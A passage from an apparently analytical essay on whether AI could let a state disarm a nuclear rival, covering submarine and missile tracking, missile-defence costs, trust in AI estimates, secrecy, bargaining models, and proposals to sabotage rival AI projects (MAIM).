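In Payne's game, the rules fixed the arsenals that the language models commanded. AI might change what an arsenal can do, by helping one state find, disable or shoot down another's weapons. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) describes a RAND report that raised this possibility after workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. The report warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about an enemy's missiles might make that enemy feel much less secure. A state could therefore start to fear a disarming advantage long before its rival had one.

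### The proposed routes

In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, say an attacker could defeat a second-strike capability by destroying the weapons, stopping launch orders from reaching them, or intercepting the missiles after launch. AI might help with each, but all three would remain very difficult.

- **Mobile missiles.** The United States probably collects more data than its analysts can read. AI could search it for missile trucks and greatly reduce the area that an attack would have to cover. But a truck can move before a weapon arrives, as Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out, and the attacker would have to track and hit all of them at about the same time.
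- **Submarines.** AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, and underwater drones might follow a submarine once the attacker had found it. But there are tens of millions of square miles of ocean to search, and most drones have little endurance and communicate poorly under water. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could ruin the attack.
- **Command systems.** Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to disrupt these, and also the hardest to assess. They might delay retaliation without preventing it. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.
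- **Missile defence.** AI might tell warheads from decoys and help engineers design cheaper interceptors. In a longer version of his argument, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success. If it fired one at each incoming missile, it could expect to stop about 24.

An attacker with better missile defences would need to destroy fewer weapons on the ground or at sea. Pimpale therefore thinks missile defence would determine whether the plan could work.

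### Could AI make the hardware cheap enough?

Pimpale argues in his June 2026 article that a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, he thinks, AI could do most of the intellectual work in making military hardware and cut the hardware's cost about tenfold. The leading state could then build large networks of surveillance satellites and underwater drones, along with tens of thousands of interceptors in space, while its rival still paid the old prices. He also expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads. A strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which would make it easier to threaten.

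Pimpale's main measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the state building missiles wins the race. The state building interceptors would win if their price fell a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold fall he forecasts would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and the rival could still add cheap decoys.

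Pimpale's evidence for a tenfold fall in costs is also incomplete. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and 31 to 51 per cent on production. If AI did all the research, development and administration for free, total costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. The remaining savings would have to come from production, which includes welding, assembly and materials. He argues that many components are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. For example, a device that satellites use to measure their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This is a good argument about some components, but it would have to apply to most of them for costs to fall tenfold.

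A tenfold fall in price would still matter. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a defence that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. At a tenth of the price, that defence would cost $17.5 billion a year. Pimpale thinks that after a successful first strike, a defence would have to deal with only a few dozen missiles, which is closer to the North Korean problem than the Russian one. But even one submarine missed by the first strike could make the problem much harder.

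Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038. He estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could gain a disarming advantage in two to five years, and that the missile defences would take three to five years to build. His forecast for software may be too slow. He expects AI to complete tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 the best models could already do many programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Factories are harder to speed up because, as Pimpale accepts, engineers would still have to run physical experiments, and mass production relies on practical knowledge that AI may not be able to supply.

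### How quickly could a rival respond?

The weaker state would not need equally good AI to protect its weapons. Lalwani points out that it could hang netting over roads or build vehicles that look and behave like missile launchers. The main options differ in how soon they would help:

| Response | How soon it could help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Send submarines to sea and launchers out of their garrisons | Almost at once, if crews are ready | More accidents, and the rival may expect an attack |
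| Damage the rival's satellites | Almost at once, if the weapons exist | Could start a war |
| Decoys, netting and tunnels | Fairly quickly, though tunnels take longer | Better sensors may eventually see through them |
| More silos, mobile launchers and submarines | Years | The leading state may be able to counter them more cheaply |
| Sabotage the rival's AI projects | Only before the lead becomes large | Could start a war |
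| Negotiate limits | Depends on the leading state | The leading state has little reason to agree |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends a new kind of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to gain an AI monopoly. Pimpale objects that sabotage would come too late once the leading state had trained the AI it needed. A government would therefore have to take a serious risk of war while the threat to its nuclear weapons was still only a forecast.

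These delays make the length of an AI lead as important as its size. Winter-Levy compares how fast a state can turn AI progress into a military advantage with how fast its rivals can adapt. Suppose A needs four years to build satellites and interceptors, and B needs two years to build enough decoys and launchers to defeat them. If B notices the construction within two years, A will never have a disarming advantage, however good its AI is.

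Now suppose A's new software can find B's launchers in data A already collects. B sees no construction, so it doesn't start its two years of work until it learns about the software. A would have an advantage for at least two years. Winter-Levy thinks a hidden improvement like this could open larger windows of opportunity than a visible build-up.

Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months. That might be long enough to exploit a breakthrough in software, but it is much too short to build a national missile defence before China has similar AI. He thinks the lead could grow if the stronger AI helped improve itself, and that the leading state could then defeat each countermeasure faster than its rival invented another. The rival has an easier task, though, because only a few of its weapons need to survive.

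### Could the owner trust it?

A government could test parts of a disarming attack but could never rehearse the whole thing. It could practise following submarines in peacetime, but even if it did so 50 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, it would have about a 30 per cent chance of losing track of at least one of six submarines at sea. The rival might also behave differently in a crisis, using decoys and tactics it had kept secret.

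Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone could have good reason to. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even AI able to match people at most tasks would not make a disarming strike reliable. The attack would be too complex, nobody could test it in the real world, and the defender would have many ways to hide or deliver its weapons.

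But leaders don't always recognise good reasons for doubt. Horowitz expects people to trust a new military use of AI too much at first, then too little after accidents and disappointments, and finally, with experience, about as much as it deserves. He cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when other reliable evidence contradicted it. During the American Civil War, by contrast, Union generals were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked well.

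Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest in the early stage, when a government may take risks in a crisis because it overestimates what AI surveillance can do. In his model, expectations become more accurate with experience, but nobody has experience of a disarming strike, so the model is less reassuring about such a strike than about most uses of AI. A government could learn how well its software recognises trucks and still be badly wrong about the attack as a whole. Horowitz adds that militaries test their systems strictly and want to keep control of nuclear weapons, so many of them may be too cautious rather than too bold.

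### Should the owner reveal it?

Even a government that trusted its disarming advantage would have trouble using it to win a dispute. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes military capabilities that may stop working once an opponent knows about them. In the 1960s the United States kept secret how well it could track Soviet missile submarines, so the ability could not frighten Soviet leaders into conceding anything. After a spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviet Union took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover some of the ability it had lost.

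Green and Long suggest that a government consider how easily it could replace a secret capability and how easily its opponent could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States developed a way to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those for nuclear weapons. It did not reveal this to the Soviets, who could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published Soviet air defence radio messages it had intercepted. It had other ways to gather such intelligence, and Soviet air defence commanders were likely to resist the expensive changes needed to prevent further interception.

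In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if they might be able to duplicate it and if they doubt that their adversary can respond effectively.

By this reasoning, a state should usually hide AI software that finds missile launchers, because a rival that knew about it might defeat it with decoys and netting. Space-based missile defences are almost impossible to hide, so they would impress a rival but also give it years to respond. The easiest advantage to keep secret is therefore the hardest to use for coercion. Pimpale sees a similar choice between a secret plan, which would bring no benefit without an attack, and a public build-up, which might persuade a rival to give in without a war.

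A state can sometimes avoid this choice by showing what a weapon does without showing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let Soviet intelligence learn that the aircraft were effective, while apparently supplying false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends revealing abilities while hiding technical details, and warns that a weapon so secret that nobody can practise with it may fail in use.

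A disarming advantage would be harder than stealth to reveal without weakening it. The Soviet Union could not make an American bomber easier to see just by knowing that stealth worked. But if A proves that it can find B's submarines by telling B where one is, B can move them, change how they operate and send more to sea, even without knowing how A found that one.

Threatening a disarming strike also gives up surprise. Pimpale thinks such a strike would be most feasible in peacetime, when most of a rival's weapons are at known bases. If A makes a demand and hints at a strike, B will probably put its forces on alert, which could shrink A's advantage.

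### Four combinations of fact and belief

If A has a disarming advantage and both governments know it, A's threat is easy to believe. For example, A may have finished its defences, and B's own analysts may have concluded that almost none of B's missiles would get through. But B must have failed to build effective countermeasures during the years when it could see A building them, so A needs a large lead that lasts for years.

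If the advantage is real but hidden, B will bargain as though it could still retaliate. A's leaders may run more risk because they expect to lose little. Both sides could then stand firm in a dispute that B would have conceded if it had known about the advantage. A could reveal its advantage at the last moment, but B might think A was bluffing.

B may instead believe in an advantage that A does not have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that the mere impression that a rival can locate nuclear forces might undermine mutual deterrence. A could use B's mistake to gain concessions or make B waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses how partial information about a weapon can lead rivals to spend heavily on defending against it. But A cannot be sure that B will respond so harmlessly. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that fear of a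 coming disarming strike could lead a state to attack first, even if the strike was technically impossible. A might not know that B held this belief, and so might not understand why B was preparing for war.

The last possibility is that only A believes in the advantage. A's software reports that it has found every launcher, but B knows a third of them are decoys and that its real ones are in tunnels. A makes demands because it thinks it is safe, and B refuses because it knows it can retaliate. B could correct A's mistake by revealing where the real launchers are, but that would let A target them.

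## Which theory predicts leverage from an AI-enabled disarming advantage?

If state A can destroy or block all of state B's retaliation, and both governments know it, both theories predict that A gains leverage, because only B still has to fear a nuclear attack. The theory of the nuclear revolution covers states that can both retaliate, and Glaser writes in Goldgeier and colleagues that its result about superiority "no longer applies" when either state cannot.

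Writers on AI therefore disagree less about theory than about whether states could still retaliate. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, ask whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will break nuclear deterrence. Pimpale thinks a large AI lead could. The leading state would then gain "enormous leverage", he thinks, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI won't end mutual vulnerability and that its coercive leverage over nuclear states "would be limited". But if he changed his mind about the technology, his own theory would lead him towards Pimpale's conclusion.

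The two theories make different predictions when the advantage is partial, uncertain or temporary. Suppose B has 300 warheads. A's advantage is partial if it can reliably destroy 270 of them, and uncertain if it has a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 300. It is temporary if in two years B will have enough decoys to defeat A's sensors.

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that most academic theorists see little value in destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons, since the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been US policy, see a huge difference between losing two American cities and losing twenty. With the payoffs used earlier, a president who thinks each additional city lost matters would accept about an 18 per cent risk of war if expected damage fell by 90 per cent, while one who thinks 30 warheads would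 ruin the country anyway would still accept only a 2 per cent risk.

### How confident would the stronger state need to be?

An uncertain advantage also affects R, the highest risk of nuclear war a state will accept. The numbers that follow are illustrative, and no author has estimated them for a real arsenal.

Suppose A values winning the dispute at 10 and submitting at −10. If war comes, A strikes first. A strike that works still costs A something, such as worldwide condemnation and fallout, so A values that outcome at −20. If the strike fails, B retaliates and A values the result at −1,000. With 90 per cent confidence in the strike, A's expected payoff from war is

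d = 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−1,000) = −118

and its R is 20 divided by 128, or about 16 per cent.

| A's confidence in its strike | d | Risk of war A will accept (R) | Chance of suffering retaliation at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1,000 | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | −510 | 4% | 1.9% |
| 90% | −118 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 99% | −29.8 | 50% | 0.5% |

The last column is R multiplied by the chance that the strike fails. A never accepts more than a 2 per cent chance of retaliation, however confident it becomes. It accepts a higher risk of war only because it expects to survive the war.

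Most of the increase in R comes as A nears certainty that a disarming strike would work. Going from no confidence to 50 per cent adds only two percentage points to R, while going from 90 to 99 per cent adds more than thirty. So even by Kroenig's reasoning, AI that made a disarming strike moderately likely to work would add little to A's leverage. The theories differ most when A is very confident but not certain. Waltz thought even a low probability of very destructive retaliation was enough to deter, so he would expect A to remain cautious at 90 per cent. Kroenig's theory implies that A would then accept about eight times as much risk as it would without the AI advantage.

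A president would also have to decide how far to trust the estimate. Suppose one group of advisers puts the chance of success at 99 per cent and another at 50 per cent, and the president thinks either group could be right. Averaging the two gives about 75 per cent, which lowers R from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent. B can encourage such doubts. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may help the side practising deception more than the side searching for weapons.

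The table also assumes that A gets to strike first. If war begins by accident and B launches first, A may have nothing left to disarm. Suppose A is 99 per cent confident that its strike would succeed but thinks it has only an even chance of striking first. Its expected payoff from war is then about −515, and its R is about 4 per cent instead of 50. Being able to find submarines therefore gives A less leverage in a chaotic crisis than one would expect from its success rate. Missile defences would help more, because they work whoever fires first.

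With these payoffs, A wouldn't want to avoid this problem by attacking deliberately before anything goes wrong, even if it were certain of success. A successful strike is worth −20 to A, and giving up the dispute is worth −10. A's threat would still have to leave something to chance. Pimpale's prediction of enormous leverage requires A to prefer attacking to conceding, either because its losses from a strike would be small enough or because the dispute is important enough.

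Leaders may hold back even if they have a disarming advantage. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate an attack and did not want to be the aggressor. The early American arsenal was small, so this is weak evidence about a state that could disarm its rival in an hour, but it is a good reason to doubt that a government will use every military advantage it has.

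### What if the weaker state expects more demands?

Suppose A demands that B withdraw from an island. B values keeping the island at 10, losing it at −10 and nuclear war at −1,000, so its R is about 2 per cent. If A is 90 per cent confident in its strike, A will accept eight times as much risk as B, and B should give way.

Now suppose B expects that if it gives up the island, A will next demand a province, and then a new government. Submitting is no longer worth −10 to B but −500:

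R = (10 + 500) / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 50%

B will now accept about three times as much risk as A, although neither arsenal has changed. If A becomes 99 per cent confident, the two will accept about the same risk, and each may reasonably hope that the other will yield. Powell found that better defences could make a nuclear attack more likely in this situation.

This matters even if B is unsure of A's intentions. If B sees a 10 per cent chance that A will later demand everything, submitting is worth −59 and B's R is about 7 per cent. If B sees an even chance, its R is about 26 per cent. A can therefore lose much of its leverage by seeming greedy.

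*Threading the Needle* cites earlier research that found coercion often fails because the challenger asks for too much or offers no assurances. It argues that confining a military operation to a small area signals to the target that the challenger doesn't plan to overthrow it, which makes a deliberate nuclear response less likely. In 1969 the Soviet Union asked China only to resume border talks, and China eventually agreed.

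A disarming advantage makes A's assurances harder to believe. When B can retaliate, it can resist the next demand too, so A has less reason to break a promise. Once B has lost that ability, it has to rely on A's restraint. So it matters what A demands. Leaving an island would not weaken B much, but giving up its submarines would make A's next demand harder to refuse. A could reassure B most convincingly by giving up some of its advantage, for instance by dismantling interceptors, but it would then lose some of its leverage.

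If A's advantage is temporary, B could leave the island now and return in two years, when its new decoys are ready. A will therefore prefer concessions that B can't reverse, such as the destruction of missile factories, but these are also the most likely to convince B that A intends to dominate it.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that any promise would be enough. They write that American promises to use a vastly superior AI only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects and to show restraint in using new AI capabilities. He accepts that promises alone could not solve the problem because the two countries don't trust each other enough.

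There are also few channels for making such promises. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) wrote in September that the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with China or Russia on nuclear weapons since New START expired.

### What does each theory predict?

The table compares the two theories when A's advantage is substantial but B might still retaliate.

| What A tries to do | Nuclear revolution theory | Superiority-brinkmanship synthesis |
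|---|---|---|
| Deter an attack on itself or an ally | Retaliation already protects A. The advantage adds little protection for the ally | A's promise to defend the ally becomes easier to believe |
| Win a limited demand | Stakes decide, which usually favours B if it is defending the status quo | A is more likely to win, especially as its confidence approaches certainty |
| Force B to accept a new regime | A fails, because B will run almost any risk | A usually fails unless it can prevent nearly all retaliation |
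| Bluff about an advantage it does not have | The bluff fails if B still expects to be able to retaliate | The bluff works if B thinks A would suffer less in a war, but A backs down if B refuses |

The theories come closest to agreeing on regime change. Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turned conflicts between major powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions in which each side bids risk. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet he thinks its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Winter-Levy adds that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it give way on issues it cares about. These are good reasons to think that AI-driven wealth would not let a state dominate a nuclear rival, but they are weaker evidence about a disarming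 advantage, because the United States can't be sure of destroying every North Korean weapon.

On deterrence, *Threading the Needle* supports a limited version of Kroenig's prediction. It predicts that superiority will help a target of coercion that has weak conventional forces but far stronger nuclear forces than the challenger. Such a state threatens to escalate as a last resort, when it is losing, and the challenger believes the threat because it feels inferior. By this account, an AI-enabled advantage would help the United States most if it were losing a conventional war over Taiwan, and much less in a dispute it had started because it felt strong.

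The article also treats second-strike capability as a matter of degree. It cites research by the political scientist Riqiang Wu in which the estimated chance of Chinese retaliation varies by scenario. If leaders think this way too, a partial advantage could give some leverage before B loses its ability to retaliate.

### Could belief alone give leverage?

Kroenig suggested in his book that states might act as if superiority matters because their leaders believe it does. B may leave the island at once if it wrongly believes that A's submarine-tracking software works.

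Jervis could also accept this result, so a concession by B is weak evidence for Kroenig's theory unless researchers also know how much risk A was willing to run. The theory predicts that A's leaders will actually accept more risk, not just appear willing to.

The impression may also have effects A did not want. Pimpale expects states that fear for their retaliation to build more weapons, shorten decision times and rely more on launch on warning, even before a rival has finished its satellites and interceptors. Launch on warning would reduce A's chance of striking first, so A could have less leverage after boasting about its AI than if it had said nothing.

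### Which crises would happen?

If B foresees A's advantage, it may drop its claim to the island before A makes any threat. The remaining crises will tend to be those in which B thinks its survival is at stake and will accept a 50 per cent risk. Looking only at those crises would understate A's leverage.

Downes and Glaser distinguish between surprise and selection. B can watch A build interceptors for years, so it takes them into account when choosing its disputes. But if A reveals in the middle of a crisis that it can find B's missile launchers, B has to reconsider a decision it has already made. The nuclear balance should matter more in the second case, which would also be a better test of Kroenig's theory, provided B believed A and couldn't simply move its launchers.

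### Would rivals sabotage the lead first?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, expects B to act before A has any advantage to use. It is about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, which might let its owner undermine nuclear deterrence. If B foresaw this, it could begin with espionage and covert interference with the training of A's models, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and think fear of sabotage could deter states from trying to dominate one another through AI.

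Hendrycks and Khoja say the activity most worth deterring is fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. They think a state that did this could leave its rivals far behind. Kimball reports that leading technologists warned in July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research.

Both nuclear theories are compatible with MAIM. A nuclear revolution theorist can agree that B would take great risks to keep its ability to retaliate. The argument for MAIM relies on B valuing life under A's dominance at something like −500 in the formula. If B expected A to ask only for an island, B would have much less reason to bomb a data centre and risk a war.

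Critics doubt that the threat would be credible. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that large data centres are hard to hide or bury, that most AI laboratories have poor security, and that a blockade of the chip supply could last months or years. Their answer is more convincing about delaying a project than about stopping it. But delay could be valuable to B, which may need only another year or two to protect its launchers and submarines.

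Rehman and colleagues also ask why the threat would make A stop. A loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or B sabotages it, so it might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum post, similarly objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no side could do better by changing its own strategy. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that A would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that B could threaten worse if A refused to negotiate. That gives A a reason to stop, but largely because of the danger of a wider war.

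B also has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it harder to observe a rival's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that autonomous research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja, who report his objection, say most projections allow months or years. Mazarr, Rehman and Mueller warn that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might start a war over a misunderstanding.

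*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a standoff of this kind may be the default outcome, and that states could make it more stable by learning more about rival projects and becoming better able to disrupt them. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be much more likely to start a war.

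Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence before disputing it. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because Cold War stability depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas a state that attacked data centres in the United States or China would be attacking a nuclear power.

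MAIM may also wrongly assume a single decisive moment. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single step would let a state disarm its rival. If he is right, B would face a partial advantage that grows slowly, which is the case the two nuclear theories disagree about most. Mazarr also finds little sign that Chinese experts expect a sudden strategic defeat. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that China might prefer to let American companies lead, and then to steal their results and put them to better use.

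### What would favour one theory over the other?

The most informative evidence would be how A's leaders respond as their expected losses fall. Suppose a president refuses to send ships through disputed waters because 300 warheads might hit the country. A year later, new software reduces the estimate to 30. If the president then sends the ships and cites the lower estimate as the reason, that would be strong evidence for Kroenig. If the president refuses again because 30 warheads would still destroy the country, the nuclear revolution theory would have passed a difficult test.

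B's decisions could also help distinguish the theories. Kroenig's theory would gain support if B gave up a minor claim after learning that fewer of its missiles would survive, while still expecting to hit a dozen of A's cities. The nuclear revolution theory would gain support if B held firm through several such reductions and gave way only when it thought nothing would survive. Researchers would need to check that B had not conceded because A's conventional forces had improved too, since the same AI would probably strengthen both those forces and A's ability to destroy B's missiles.

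The timing of any sabotage would be weaker evidence. If B attacked A's AI projects to keep A from gaining even the ability to limit its losses, B's leaders presumably thought a partial advantage was worth something, but they might have feared that it would soon become complete.

Some of the most dramatic outcomes would not support one theory over the other, because both predict that B would hide its missiles, resist a demand for its own overthrow, and have little bargaining power once everyone knows that it can't retaliate.
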